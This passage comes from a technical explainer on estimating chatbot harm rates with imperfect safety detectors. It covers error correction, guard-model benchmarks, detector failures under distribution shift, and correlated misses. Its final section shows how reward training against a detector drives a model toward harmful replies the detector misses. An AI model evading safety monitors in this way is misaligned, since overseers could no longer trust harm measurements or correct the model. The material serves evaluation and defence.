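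The low group still makes the estimate unstable. In nine samples out of ten, none of its 500 labeled replies is harmful, so the estimated number of misses stays at about 80 and recall comes out at 92%. In the tenth, one harmful reply turns up, which adds 190 to the estimated misses and lowers the recall estimate to 77%. Even so, the typical error in the estimated number of misses is about a third smaller than with 1,000 labels drawn at random. Without the weights, 20 harmful replies in 1,000 labels would suggest a miss rate of 2% among passed replies instead of 0.1%.

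Researchers in other fields use the same design. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses a language model to find pregnancies mentioned in police crash reports. It sampled heavily where the model was least certain, took random draws from both ends of the scale, and weighted each report by the inverse of its chance of selection.

Recall can be low even when an audit of passed replies finds no harm. Suppose people label 300 randomly chosen passed replies and all are harmless. If 1% of passed replies were harmful, a sample of 300 would still come out clean about 5% of the time, so the audit can't rule out a 1% rate at the usual 95% confidence level. (Dividing 3 by the sample size gives this limit approximately.) One percent of the 97,120 passed replies is 971 missed harmful replies. With 900 caught, recall could be as low as 900 / 1,871, or 48%. To show that recall is at least 80%, an evaluator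 would need a clean sample of about 1,300. But this detector misses 100 harmful replies, so a sample of that size would contain at least one of them about three times in four, and the evaluator would then need even more labels.

Labellers can make recall look better than it is by overlooking harmful replies. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, study the prevalence effect, the tendency of people to miss more positive cases when positive cases are rare. They are very rare in a sample of passed replies, where about one in a thousand is harmful. If labellers overlook 30% of the harmful replies there, only 70 of the detector's 100 misses are counted and recall appears to be 93%. Epping and Caplin ran a field experiment on a medical labelling platform where 20% of the unlabelled cases were positive, and varied the share of positives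 among the practice cases that came with feedback. They recommend adjusting that share, asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and recalibrating the answers before combining them. An audit of chatbot replies could apply this by mixing known harmful replies into the labellers' queue and leaving them out of the count.

### From the reported rate back to the true rate

A grader's reported harm rate is the share of replies that it flags. The flags come from two sources, so:

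reported rate = recall × h + false positive rate × (1 − h)

In the example, this is 0.90 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% = 0.9% + 1.98% = 2.88%, almost three times the true rate. False positives raise the reported rate and misses lower it, and the true harm rate determines which effect is larger. For this detector, the two cancel at a true harm rate of 16.7%. Above that, the reported rate is too low. At a true rate of 50%, for example, the reported rate would be 46%.

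The same equation shows how detector errors affect differences between harm rates. If a model's true harm rate doubles from 1% to 2% and the detector's error rates stay the same, the reported rate rises from 2.88% to 3.76%, an increase of less than a third.

When harm is very rare, the false positive rate matters much more than recall. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a policy that one item in 1,000 violates. A labelling model with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would produce a harm estimate almost twice the true rate, and about half of its detections would be false. OpenAI's estimate of 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 conversation turns is even lower. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless turn in 10,000 would produce an estimate of 10 per 100,000 on traffic with no harassment.

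If the evaluator knows both error rates, simple algebra recovers the true rate:

h = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For the example, this is (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or 0.88% / 0.88, which is 1%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose it as standard practice for language-model judges, together with a confidence interval. Their interval accounts for uncertainty in the reported rate and also in the two error rates, which the evaluator has to estimate from human labels. In the notation of the example, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

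[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − h)² × F(1 − F)/m₀ + h² × R(1 − R)/m₁ ] / (R − F)²

Here r is the reported rate, n the number of replies the detector judged, F the false positive rate, R the recall, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of harmless and harmful replies people labelled. Running the detector on more replies shrinks only the first term, which is already very small in the example. The second term dominates because (1 − h)² is nearly 1 while h² is 0.0001. With 1,000 labelled harmless replies, the 95% interval around the corrected rate of 1% runs from about zero to 2%. With 10,000, it runs from about 0.7% to 1.3%.

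The corrected rate is more sensitive to errors in the false positive rate than to errors in recall. If the evaluator believes that recall is 80% instead of 90%, the corrected rate is 1.13%. Using a false positive rate of 2.5% instead of 2% gives a corrected rate of 0.43%, and using 2.9% gives a negative rate. Most of the labelling effort should therefore go into harmless replies. Under the variance formula, the best split for this detector is about 46 labelled harmless replies for every harmful one. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of around ten replies of each kind and using it to decide how to divide the rest.

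Some researchers avoid the correction when harm is rare. *Counting the Uncounted* concludes that at a rate near one in a thousand, any imperfection in the false positive rate can make the corrected count meaningless. It therefore applies the correction only to reports picked out by a first search, 78% of which were genuine cases. A chatbot developer could likewise correct the rate only among replies selected by a sensitive first filter, but the count would exclude any harm the filter missed. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* favors monitoring recall and the false positive rate, and leaving the reported rate uncorrected when the false positive rate is far below it, because an uncertain correction adds noise.

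### A correction that makes the ranking worse

The correction fails when error rates measured on one dialogue model don't hold for another. Suppose 2% of a newer model's replies are harmful, and the detector catches only 30% of that harm:

| | Original model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 1% | 2% |
| Recall | 90% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 2% |
| Reported harm rate | 2.88% | 2.56% |
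| Corrected with the original model's recall | 1.00% | 0.64% |
| Corrected with each model's own recall | 1.00% | 2.00% |

The newer model is twice as harmful as the original but appears safer. Correcting its reported rate of 2.56% with the recall measured on the original model gives 0.64%, which widens its apparent advantage from 0.32 to 0.36 percentage points. The corrected figure seems to account for detector error, and the detector's verdicts can't reveal the mistake, because a detector with unchanged recall would also report 2.56% for a model with 0.64% harm. Only human labels on the newer model's own replies can distinguish the two cases. This error can easily arise when a model has been trained against the detector.

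Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. He compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers, and had other language models judge whether each answer was correct. On biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction with error rates shared between the two models increased the estimated gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (J of 0.09, close to guessing) than Qwen's (0.38). With error rates measured separately for each model, the interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

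A mistake in the assumed error rates does more damage when the judge is weaker, because the correction divides by J. Dividing by 0.88, as in the invented example, hardly enlarges the mistake, but dividing by 0.3 more than triples it. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each model, the difference in J between models, and confidence intervals for both. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, evaluators shouldn't use the same error rates for both models.

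A shared correction can mislead even when the models pass that check. On mathematics questions, the two models were only 0.3 points apart and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. Yet the shared correction put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded a tie. Fiedler's experiments concern right and wrong answers. Harm is usually rarer than wrong answers, so evaluators have fewer positive examples for measuring recall on each model, and the check is likely to be even weaker.

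### Combining many verdicts with a few human labels

A different way to use human labels is to measure the detector's net error directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a large set with only machine predictions and a small random sample with both predictions and human labels. For a harm rate, their estimate is:

estimated harm rate = reported rate on the large set − (reported rate on the sample − human-labelled harm rate on the sample)

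The part in brackets, called the rectifier, is how much the detector overstates the harm rate on replies that people have checked. Suppose people label 1,000 replies drawn at random from the example, including both flagged and passed ones. They would find about ten harmful replies, while the detector would flag about 29. The rectifier is 2.9% − 1.0%, or 1.9 points, and the estimated harm rate is 2.88% − 1.9%, or 0.98%. The evaluator doesn't need to estimate recall or the false positive rate separately.

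The method doesn't require an accurate detector, but it does assume that the labelled sample and the large set come from the same population, and that nobody trained or tuned the detector on the labelled sample. It also assumes that the human labels are right, since the method uses them as the truth.

How much the detector helps depends on how its errors compare with the natural variation in the labels. The 95% margin of error is:

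1.96 × √( variance of (verdict − label) / labelled replies + variance of verdicts / replies in the large set )

With human labels alone, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(variance of labels / number of labelled replies). The combined method therefore gives a smaller margin only if the detector's errors vary less than the labels do, which is difficult when harm is rare. The example detector makes 2,080 mistakes on 100,000 replies, of which only 1,000 are harmful, so subtracting its errors adds more noise than its verdicts remove.

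A later version, PPI++, handles this by deciding how much weight to give the detector:

estimated harm rate = human-labelled harm rate on the sample + λ × (reported rate on the large set − reported rate on the sample)

If λ is 1, this is the original method, and if λ is 0, it ignores the detector. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each estimator and the best value of λ, which for the example is about 0.3. Their formulas give these approximate margins of error for 1,000 randomly chosen human labels and 100,000 detector verdicts:

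| Method | 1% of replies harmful | Half of replies harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.6 points | ±3.1 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±1.0 points | ±1.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.9 points | ±1.5 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±0.5 points | ±1.5 points |

On the half-harmful set, all three combined methods cut the margin roughly in half. At 1% harm, two of them are worse than using the human labels alone, and PPI++ is only slightly better, though these margins are rough because they depend on about ten harmful replies. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, which fits the table. They also prove that, under their assumptions, PPI++ with the best λ is as efficient as any method can be for yes-or-no verdicts. For rare harm, though, the comparison with human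 labels alone is more useful, because an evaluator with only 1,000 labels may gain little from 100,000 automated verdicts.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to improve estimates from small samples by limiting how bad the judge is assumed to be. They use the human labels to set plausible ranges for the judge's recall and false positive rate, then find the combination of failure rate, recall and false positive rate within those ranges that makes the observed labels and verdicts most probable. The limits prevent implausible estimates when labels are few, but introduce some bias if a true error rate lies outside its range. In their tests, this reduced the mean squared error by up to 9% compared with other methods that treat all replies alike. Grouping the replies by the judge's confidence, estimating each group separately and combining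 the weighted results brought the reduction to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarcest.

The methods also differ in which old labels an evaluator can reuse. Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference needs the detector's average error to be the same in the labelled sample and the large set, and that this average changes with the harm rate. On a half-harmful test set, the example detector reports a harm rate of 46%, which is 4 points too low. Adding those 4 points to the reported rate of 2.88% gives 6.88%, almost seven times the true rate. The Rogan-Gladen correction can use labels from the same test set and still give the true rate of 1%, because recall and the false positive rate are the same in both sets. It fails when they differ, as with the newer model above.

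Another common adjustment multiplies the reported rate by precision, which assumes that precision measured on one set of replies also holds for the replies being scored. Using the 31% precision from the original replies reduces the rate from 2.88% to 0.9%, which excludes the harm that the detector missed. Using the 98% precision from the half-harmful test set gives 2.8%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* applies this adjustment to attack success rates, and several fall sharply.

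All of these methods still need human labels for the model being evaluated. Fiedler's results support using PPI++ with labels from each model, but even that put Gemma's lead in biology at about 14 points instead of 4.8.

### When any flagged reply counts

Safety tests often sample several replies to each harmful request and count the request as a successful attack if the detector flags any of them. This makes sense if every flag is correct, because an attacker can also try many times and needs to succeed only once. But each additional reply is also another chance for a false positive. If all N replies are harmless and the errors are independent, the chance that the detector flags at least one is:

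1 − (1 − false positive rate)^N

For the example detector, with its false positive rate of 2%, the chances are as follows:

| Replies per request | Harmless model: at least one flag | Model with 1% harm: at least one flag | Model with 1% harm: at least one harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 25% | 10% |
| 50 | 64% | 77% | 40% |
| 100 | 87% | 95% | 63% |

With 100 replies per request, a model that never produces harm would show an attack success rate of 87%. A model that produces harm in 1% of replies would show a rate only 8 points higher, although an attacker would actually get a harmful reply from it on 63% of requests. With the 10,000 attempts that the Best-of-N attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* can make, both models would score 100%. When a report compares an attack using 10,000 attempts with one using a single attempt, part of the difference therefore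 comes from giving the detector more chances to be wrong.

In practice, errors are not independent, because replies to the same request tend to share words and topics. A detector that reacts to "shoot" may flag all 100 replies to the wedding photographer and none of the 100 replies to someone asking about soup. This clustering makes false positives accumulate more slowly on average than the formula predicts. It also means more samples won't correct the result for the photographer's request.

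*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. At the example detector's precision of 31%, one flagged reply has a 31% chance of being harmful, while the chance that at least one of five is harmful is 1 − 0.69^5, or about 85%, again if the errors are independent. They usually aren't, so it is safer to have a person read the flagged replies before counting the attack as a success. This review catches false positives, but a request whose only harmful reply went unflagged will still count as a failed attack.

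## How accurate are detectors on models and conversations they were not built for?

Developers publish a detector's precision and recall on particular test sets, but evaluators apply the detector to other replies. Distribution shift is any difference between the replies a detector was built or tested on and the replies it now judges. The new replies may come from a new dialogue model, cover a more technical topic, or express the same content in a different style. Detectors miss a good deal of harm even on the public test sets, where the shift is usually smallest.

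### Results on public test sets

In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a range of guard models on about 7,800 replies from five public test sets and reported F1 and recall. The precision column below is calculated from those two figures and is approximate because both are averages over the five sets.

| Guard model | F1 | Recall | Precision (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 64.4% | 52.5% | 83% |
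| WildGuard | 77.9% | 72.3% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose mode | 79.1% | 74.2% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 81.3% | 83.0% | 80% |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 81.4% | 86.3% | 77% |
| RealGuard 8B (the paper's own) | 81.6% | 83.0% | 80% |

Llama Guard 4, the newest of Meta's guard models in the comparison, missed nearly half of the harmful replies. WildGuard, from the research institute Ai2, missed a little over a quarter. Their precision is about the same, so nearly all of the difference in F1 comes from recall. The F1 scores in the last four rows are within three points of each other, but recall ranges from 74% to 86%. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence against jailbreaks, reports figures similar to Llama Guard 4's for a version of Llama Guard on 500 other replies, with 84.7% precision and 55.5% recall.

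The choice of test set affects F1 more than the choice of guard. WildGuard's F1 is 94.7% on XSTest, where the prompts sound risky but are mostly harmless, and 64.1% on SafeRLHF. This 30-point gap is larger than the 17-point gap between the best and worst guards' averages. Some of the difference between WildGuard's two scores reflects the policy differences described earlier.

A detector's training data may also come from the same datasets as its tests. Liu and colleagues trained their model on a collection that includes the training portions of WildGuard's dataset and BeaverTails, and the test portions of those two datasets supply about 60% of the replies in the comparison. Testing on held-out examples from the same dataset is legitimate, but it measures how well a detector learned that dataset's style and labelling conventions, and is weaker evidence of how the detector will perform on chatbots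 released later.

A detector can even get a respectable average while judging mainly by the prompt rather than the reply. The early version of Lenin and colleagues' detector did this and had an average F1 of 72.8% on six public test sets. Further training on 106,043 replies written to correct this raised the average to 83.6%. Lenin and colleagues also warn against rules that flag a reply only after a long run of suspicious tokens. Such rules do well on public tests, where most harmful replies are long, but can never flag a harmful answer of two or three tokens.

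*TRACE*, a benchmark from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco, tests 18 guard models on 5,000 replies. The replies come from two Qwen and two Gemma models, and one of each pair is a version altered to stop refusing. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard 8B did best, with 83.1% precision, 89.4% recall and an F1 of 86.1%. WildGuard (F1 69.9%) and Llama Guard 4 (F1 62.9%) were again well behind. Both had higher precision than recall, as did guards from Nvidia and OpenAI. Llama Guard 2 and Google's ShieldGemma had higher recall than precision and flagged many harmless replies.

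Even the best-performing detector flagged 14.8% of the harmless replies in TRACE, which would make it hard to use on ordinary traffic. If one reply in a hundred were harmful, that rate would reduce its precision to about 6%.

TRACE's ranking may also favour some of the guards. Its unsafe prompts come from S-Eval, an earlier benchmark. One of the 18 guards, Octopus, was trained on S-Eval data, and several of S-Eval's creators also worked on YuFeng-XGuard. The labels are majority votes of three language models, one of them from the Qwen family, and the three guards with the highest F1 are all built on Qwen models. If a guard makes the same mistake as the majority of the labelling models, its answer is scored as correct. YuFeng-XGuard's lead may be real, but a test with human labels and prompts unrelated to the guards would be better evidence.

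### The same content in another style

The cleanest way to study distribution shift is to change one thing about a reply and keep its harmfulness fixed. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) did this in *Know Thy Judge* with 100 replies, half of them harmful, from a dataset that three people had labelled. They had a language model rewrite each reply as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A person then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and the new labels matched the original ones in 99% to 100% of cases. The researchers ran four detectors on every version, including the judge that comes with HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests.

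The story versions caused the most trouble. Precision in this table follows from the error rates that Eiras and colleagues report:

| Detector | False negative rate, original | False negative rate, story | Precision, original | Precision, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge | 0.12 | 0.36 | 80% | 82% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 83% | 88% |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.12 | 89% | 94% |
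| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 89% | 84% |

The HarmBench judge's false negative rate tripled when the same harmful content was written like fiction, and doubled, to 0.24, when it was written like news. Formatting the content as bulleted lists made little difference to any of the detectors.

For three of the four detectors, precision rose and recall fell. These detectors flagged fewer replies, both harmful and harmless, much as they would have with higher thresholds. A team that checked its detector only by reading flagged replies would therefore see precision improve without seeing that the detector was missing more harmful replies.

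The sample is small, so WildGuard's rise from 0.02 to 0.12, or from one missed harmful reply to six, could be chance. The HarmBench judge's rise from six misses to 18 is unlikely to be chance, and it occurred even though some of the 100 replies come from HarmBench itself, which should have given the judge an advantage.

ShieldGemma 9B missed half of the harmful replies here even before the rewriting, and flagged only 10% of the harmless ones. In TRACE, the same model flagged far too much. The two teams may have given it different instructions or thresholds. A detector described as "cautious" or "permissive" in one setup may not behave that way in another.

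Eiras and colleagues also tried deliberate attacks on the detectors, and in the worst cases a detector passed every harmful reply.

### New models and specialised topics

Dialogue models write differently, and this alone can change a detector's results. In TRACE, ShieldGemma 9B had an F1 of 62% on replies from the Qwen models and 51% on those from the Gemma models, although Google built ShieldGemma from Gemma. Nvidia's guard did better on Gemma's replies, with 84% against 79% on Qwen's. YuFeng-XGuard 8B varied by less than two points. These comparisons need some care because F1 also depends on how common harm is. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2, which flag too much, both did worse on Gemma's replies, but this could also happen if a smaller share of those replies were harmful.

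*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) provides better evidence because a person labelled the replies that the detector passed as well as those it flagged. The study concerns assistants that keep notes from earlier tasks and consult them later. The researchers compared 855 pairs of replies, one written with such a memory and one without, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a prompted judge. The figures below come from their counts:

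| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate according to the human annotator | 9.7% | 20.7% |
| Harm rate reported by the judge | 13.3% | 33.6% |
| Recall | 95% | 99% |
| False positive rate | 4.5% | 16.5% |
| Precision | 69% | 61% |

Memory made the assistants less safe, but the judge measured an effect of 20 percentage points when the actual effect was 11. The judge's false positive rate more than tripled on replies written with memory. Precision fell by only eight points because harm was also more common among those replies. If the harm rate had stayed at 9.7%, precision would have dropped to 39%.

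A shared correction fails in this situation. Applying the Rogan-Gladen formula to the replies written with memory, using error rates measured on the replies written without memory, gives a harm rate of 32%, compared with the human annotator's 20.7%.

Safety training can also make a model's replies harder to judge. In *AnchorRep*, the researchers confirmed by hand 13 successful jailbreaks of a Llama 3 model that they had trained to resist attacks. Their keyword rules could not settle any of the 13, so all of them went to WildGuard for a decision. They attribute this to subtler, more borderline replies from defended models. The sample is tiny, but a shift toward replies that are harder to judge would matter to developers who train a model against a detector.

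Detectors are also less accurate on technical subjects. *ExpGuard* (2026) tested guard models on three specialised domains, with each guard's threshold set so that it flagged 1% of harmless replies. Llama Guard 3 caught 67% of the harmful replies in one domain but only 40% and 37% in the other two. Allowing a false positive rate of 5% raised its average recall from 48% to 65%. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* similarly found that prompted judges were generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. The judges also gave different verdicts on translations and paraphrases of the same reply. Detectors probably miss bad financial advice because it uses the same vocabulary as good advice, while violent content often contains obviously violent words.

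*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found an even larger drop in accuracy on unfamiliar material, though it tested detectors on users' requests, not on replies. The study gave ten guard models 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard 8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell by only 6.5 points.

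Young suspects that some guards had seen the public prompts during training. That is plausible, but his comparison can't separate familiarity from difficulty, because many of the new prompts were deliberately subtler, presenting harmful requests as research or business tasks. All but ten of the new prompts were also harmful, so accuracy on them is almost the same as recall, while the public prompts included hundreds of ordinary questions. To isolate the effect of familiarity, a researcher would need new prompts that match the public ones in difficulty and in the share that is harmful.

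### The "coin flip" result

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the worst results for current detectors. The paper tests four open models, from the very small Gemma 3 1B to Qwen3 32B, on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. It uses five methods, ranging from asking directly to automated attacks that make thousands of attempts. People then labelled 6,642 replies that the detector StrongREJECT had flagged.

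The labellers scored each reply from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful. They judged whether a reply was an attempt to comply, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired labellers for the rest. When they reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

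The researchers then tested four other detectors: Llama Guard 3, the HarmBench judge, JailJudge and Aegis-Guard. For the main comparison, they selected 2,746 replies, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each model and attack, so random guessing would be right half the time. Average accuracy was between 50% and 60%. The HarmBench judge was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to direct requests and on 58% of the larger Gemma model's. The nearly diagonal ROC curves described earlier show that changing the threshold didn't help.

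Errors of this size can reverse a comparison between attacks. On Gemma 3 1B, the Best-of-N attack had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by StrongREJECT's precision on that attack. Much of its apparent success had come from harmless replies that StrongREJECT flagged. Correcting for precision alone still leaves out the harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed.

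The near-chance figure describes a selected and unusually hard set of replies. In an invented example, an attack produces 1,000 replies, of which 850 are plain refusals that any detector would pass. StrongREJECT flags the other 150, and a second detector judges half of those correctly. The second detector's accuracy is then 50% on the flagged replies but 92.5% on all 1,000. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured something like accuracy on the flagged replies, but its claim that safety judges do little better than a coin flip reads as if it applied to all replies.

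The selected set is still right for some purposes. Researchers often use a second detector to confirm what the first has flagged, and these results suggest that the second detector may add very little. But the study leaves StrongREJECT's recall unknown, and it can't show how well the other four detectors would have done on the harm StrongREJECT missed.

The March 2026 preprint also gives inconsistent figures for how many of the labelled replies were harmful. It reports 1,437 harmful replies (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. The paper states that the number of replies falls steadily from level 1 to level 5 of the harm scale, which fits 22% harmful better. If 22% is right, StrongREJECT's precision on these attacks was only 22%. The discrepancy affects any estimate of how far attack success rates are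 inflated, but not the balanced comparison of the other four detectors.

Other recent studies found much better agreement between detectors and people. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a person labelled 185 replies in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two without seeing the verdicts of the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The person and the judge agreed with a kappa of 0.86 on whether a reply gave useful harmful content. The researchers deliberately included extra unsafe replies, which tends to raise kappa, but agreement was still far better than chance. The judge in *Remembering More, Risking More* also caught nearly all of the harm that a person found.

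Both studies used large general-purpose models as judges, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four detectors built specifically for safety. Unlike that paper, neither study restricted its sample to replies that another detector had flagged. Both differences probably contribute to the better results, but no study has yet separated their effects by running a current general-purpose judge on the 6,642 labelled replies.

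### Why a panel of detectors makes the same mistakes

If one detector is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to ask several and take a majority vote. Suppose each of several detectors catches 80% of harmful replies. If their misses are independent, voting works well, because two detectors will seldom miss the same reply. But suppose that one harmful reply in ten is of a kind that every detector misses, and that the remaining misses are independent. Each detector still has 80% recall, but the combined results are worse:

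| Method | Recall, all misses independent | Recall, 10% of harm missed by all |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 80% | 80% |
| Majority of three | 90% | 87% |
| Majority of eleven | 99% | 90% |
| Flag if any of three does | 99% | 90% |

If all the detectors miss the same 10% of harmful replies, adding more detectors like them cannot raise recall above 90%. Flagging a reply whenever any detector flags it also combines their false alarms. Three detectors that each flag 2% of harmless replies would together flag nearly 6% if those errors were independent.

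Different detectors are likely to make some of the same mistakes because their training overlaps. TRACE describes 18 guards and lists HH-RLHF, a public collection of rated conversations, in the training data of both ShieldGemma and several versions of Llama Guard. Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard start from the same Qwen3 models. One detector can also influence the labels used to train others, as WildGuard did with Aegis2.0.

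*A Coin Flip for Safety* looked for shared mistakes directly. The researchers gave each reply a concordance score based on how the four detectors voted:

concordance = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of detectors that label the reply harmful. The agreement score is 1 if all four detectors agree, about 0.19 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. A high agreement score did not reliably indicate accuracy, since the detectors were almost unanimous and consistently wrong on several requests. Averaging the detectors' own scores didn't produce a clear relationship with the human ratings either.

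In a second test, the researchers took replies that all but one of the detectors had misjudged and checked whether the remaining detector was right. For three of the four detectors, accuracy on such replies was between 17% and 30%, compared with 51% to 59% overall. If the detectors' errors were independent, the two accuracies would have been about the same. The detectors may have the same blind spots, or they may share a definition of harm that differs from that of the labellers, who counted useless instructions as harmful if the model was trying to comply. In either case, a vote among the detectors would not recover the human label.

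The paper also offers a set of 41 requests on which the detectors are more reliable. Restricting the evaluation to these raises average accuracy to 70%, from 57% or 53% (the paper gives both figures). This makes comparisons between models less noisy, but it leaves out the kinds of harm that detectors are worst at recognising, so a model could get worse on those without any change in its score.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that detectors that read users' requests missed some of the same ones. He tested four guard models and three detectors that read the dialogue model's internal activations. When he had harmful requests reworded to be less explicit, the dialogue model answered more of them and the detectors flagged fewer. The detectors were therefore weakest on the requests the model was more likely to answer, which matter most because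 a missed request does no harm if the model refuses it.

Karne then tried combining detectors on 344 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. With its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless requests, the best single detector, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of the 344. The best pair, which raised a flag if either detector did, missed 108 but also flagged 1.8% of harmless requests. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116, only 8 more than the pair.

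When Karne held every combination to the same 1% false-alarm rate, no pair of this kind beat the best single detector, and averaging two detectors' scores did so for only one of the 21 pairs. In 15 pairs, both detectors missed the same request more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A combination of all seven detectors missed 184 requests, 31 more than gpt-oss-safeguard alone.

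## Why does a model trained against a detector come to evade it?

A dialogue model can come to evade a detector without any plan to deceive it or any information that it exists. Reward training makes every kind of reply that passes the detector more likely, including harmful replies that the detector misses. Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic in much the same way, because the drug kills the susceptible ones and the survivors multiply.

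*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, attributes the problem partly to compression. An evaluator reduces the many features people care about in a reply to a single score, so very different replies can earn the same reward. If a harmful reply and a harmless one both pass, the reward doesn't favor the harmless one.

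### The optimum of reward training

Developers usually want a model to earn more reward without drifting far from its starting version, which already writes sensible text. A common training objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drift:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the replies that the new model writes, and it is zero if nothing has changed. β sets the weight of the penalty. When β is small, the reward dominates, so optimisation pressure is high.

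For any one prompt, the model that maximises this objective has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The old probability is how often the starting model gives a particular reply, and the new probability is how often the optimised model gives it. The reward is the reply's numerical score. exp is the exponential function, so exp(2) is about 7.4. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after multiplying, we divide each result by the total to make the new probabilities add up to 1.

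*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula in a few lines. It sets the derivative of the objective to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1. Each reply's new log-probability is then its old one plus reward/β plus a constant that is the same for every reply. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists had derived related results by 2007, before language-model researchers largely rediscovered them.

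If two replies earn the same reward, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. Training on a detector's verdicts can therefore change the ratio of flagged to passing replies, but at the optimum it doesn't change the ratio of safe replies to harmful replies the detector misses.

### Concentration

Suppose that of every 100 replies a model gives, 90 are safe, 8 are harmful and flagged, and 2 are harmful and missed. (The numbers are invented.) A reply earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if the detector flags it. At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies passing replies by exp(2), or 7.4, and flagged replies by exp(0), or 1. The 90 safe replies get a weight of 665, the missed harm 14.8 and the flagged harm 8. Dividing by the total of 688 gives the third row of this table:

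| β | Safe | Harmful and flagged | Harmful and missed | True harm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 8% | 2% | 10% | 80% |
| 1 | 94.8% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 5.2% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 96.7% | 1.2% | 2.1% | 3.3% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 97.7% | 0.16% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 7% |
| Approaching 0 | 97.8% | 0% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 0% |

The detector classifies any given reply the same way throughout training. Its recall falls from 80% to 7% because the model has almost stopped producing the harmful replies it detects but still produces those it misses.

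This is concentration, in which harm falls overall but the detector misses a growing share of what remains. Training cuts the true harm rate by more than three quarters, but at β = 0.25 the reported rate drops from 8% to 0.16%, a fiftyfold reduction. Correcting that figure with the recall measured before training gives 0.16% / 0.8, or 0.2%, which is less than a tenth of the true rate after training.

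Missed harm also grows slightly, from 2% to 2.2%, because the probability that flagged replies lose goes to the replies that pass. The ratio of missed harm to safe replies stays at 2 to 90, so missed harm can't grow much this way.

### Escape

In escape, the amount of harm the detector misses grows during training, possibly until the model is no safer than before. Escape requires training to favor undetected harmful replies over safe ones, and a second reward can cause this. Most developers also reward helpfulness, and when a user asks for something harmful, a reply that complies may be rated more helpful than one that declines.

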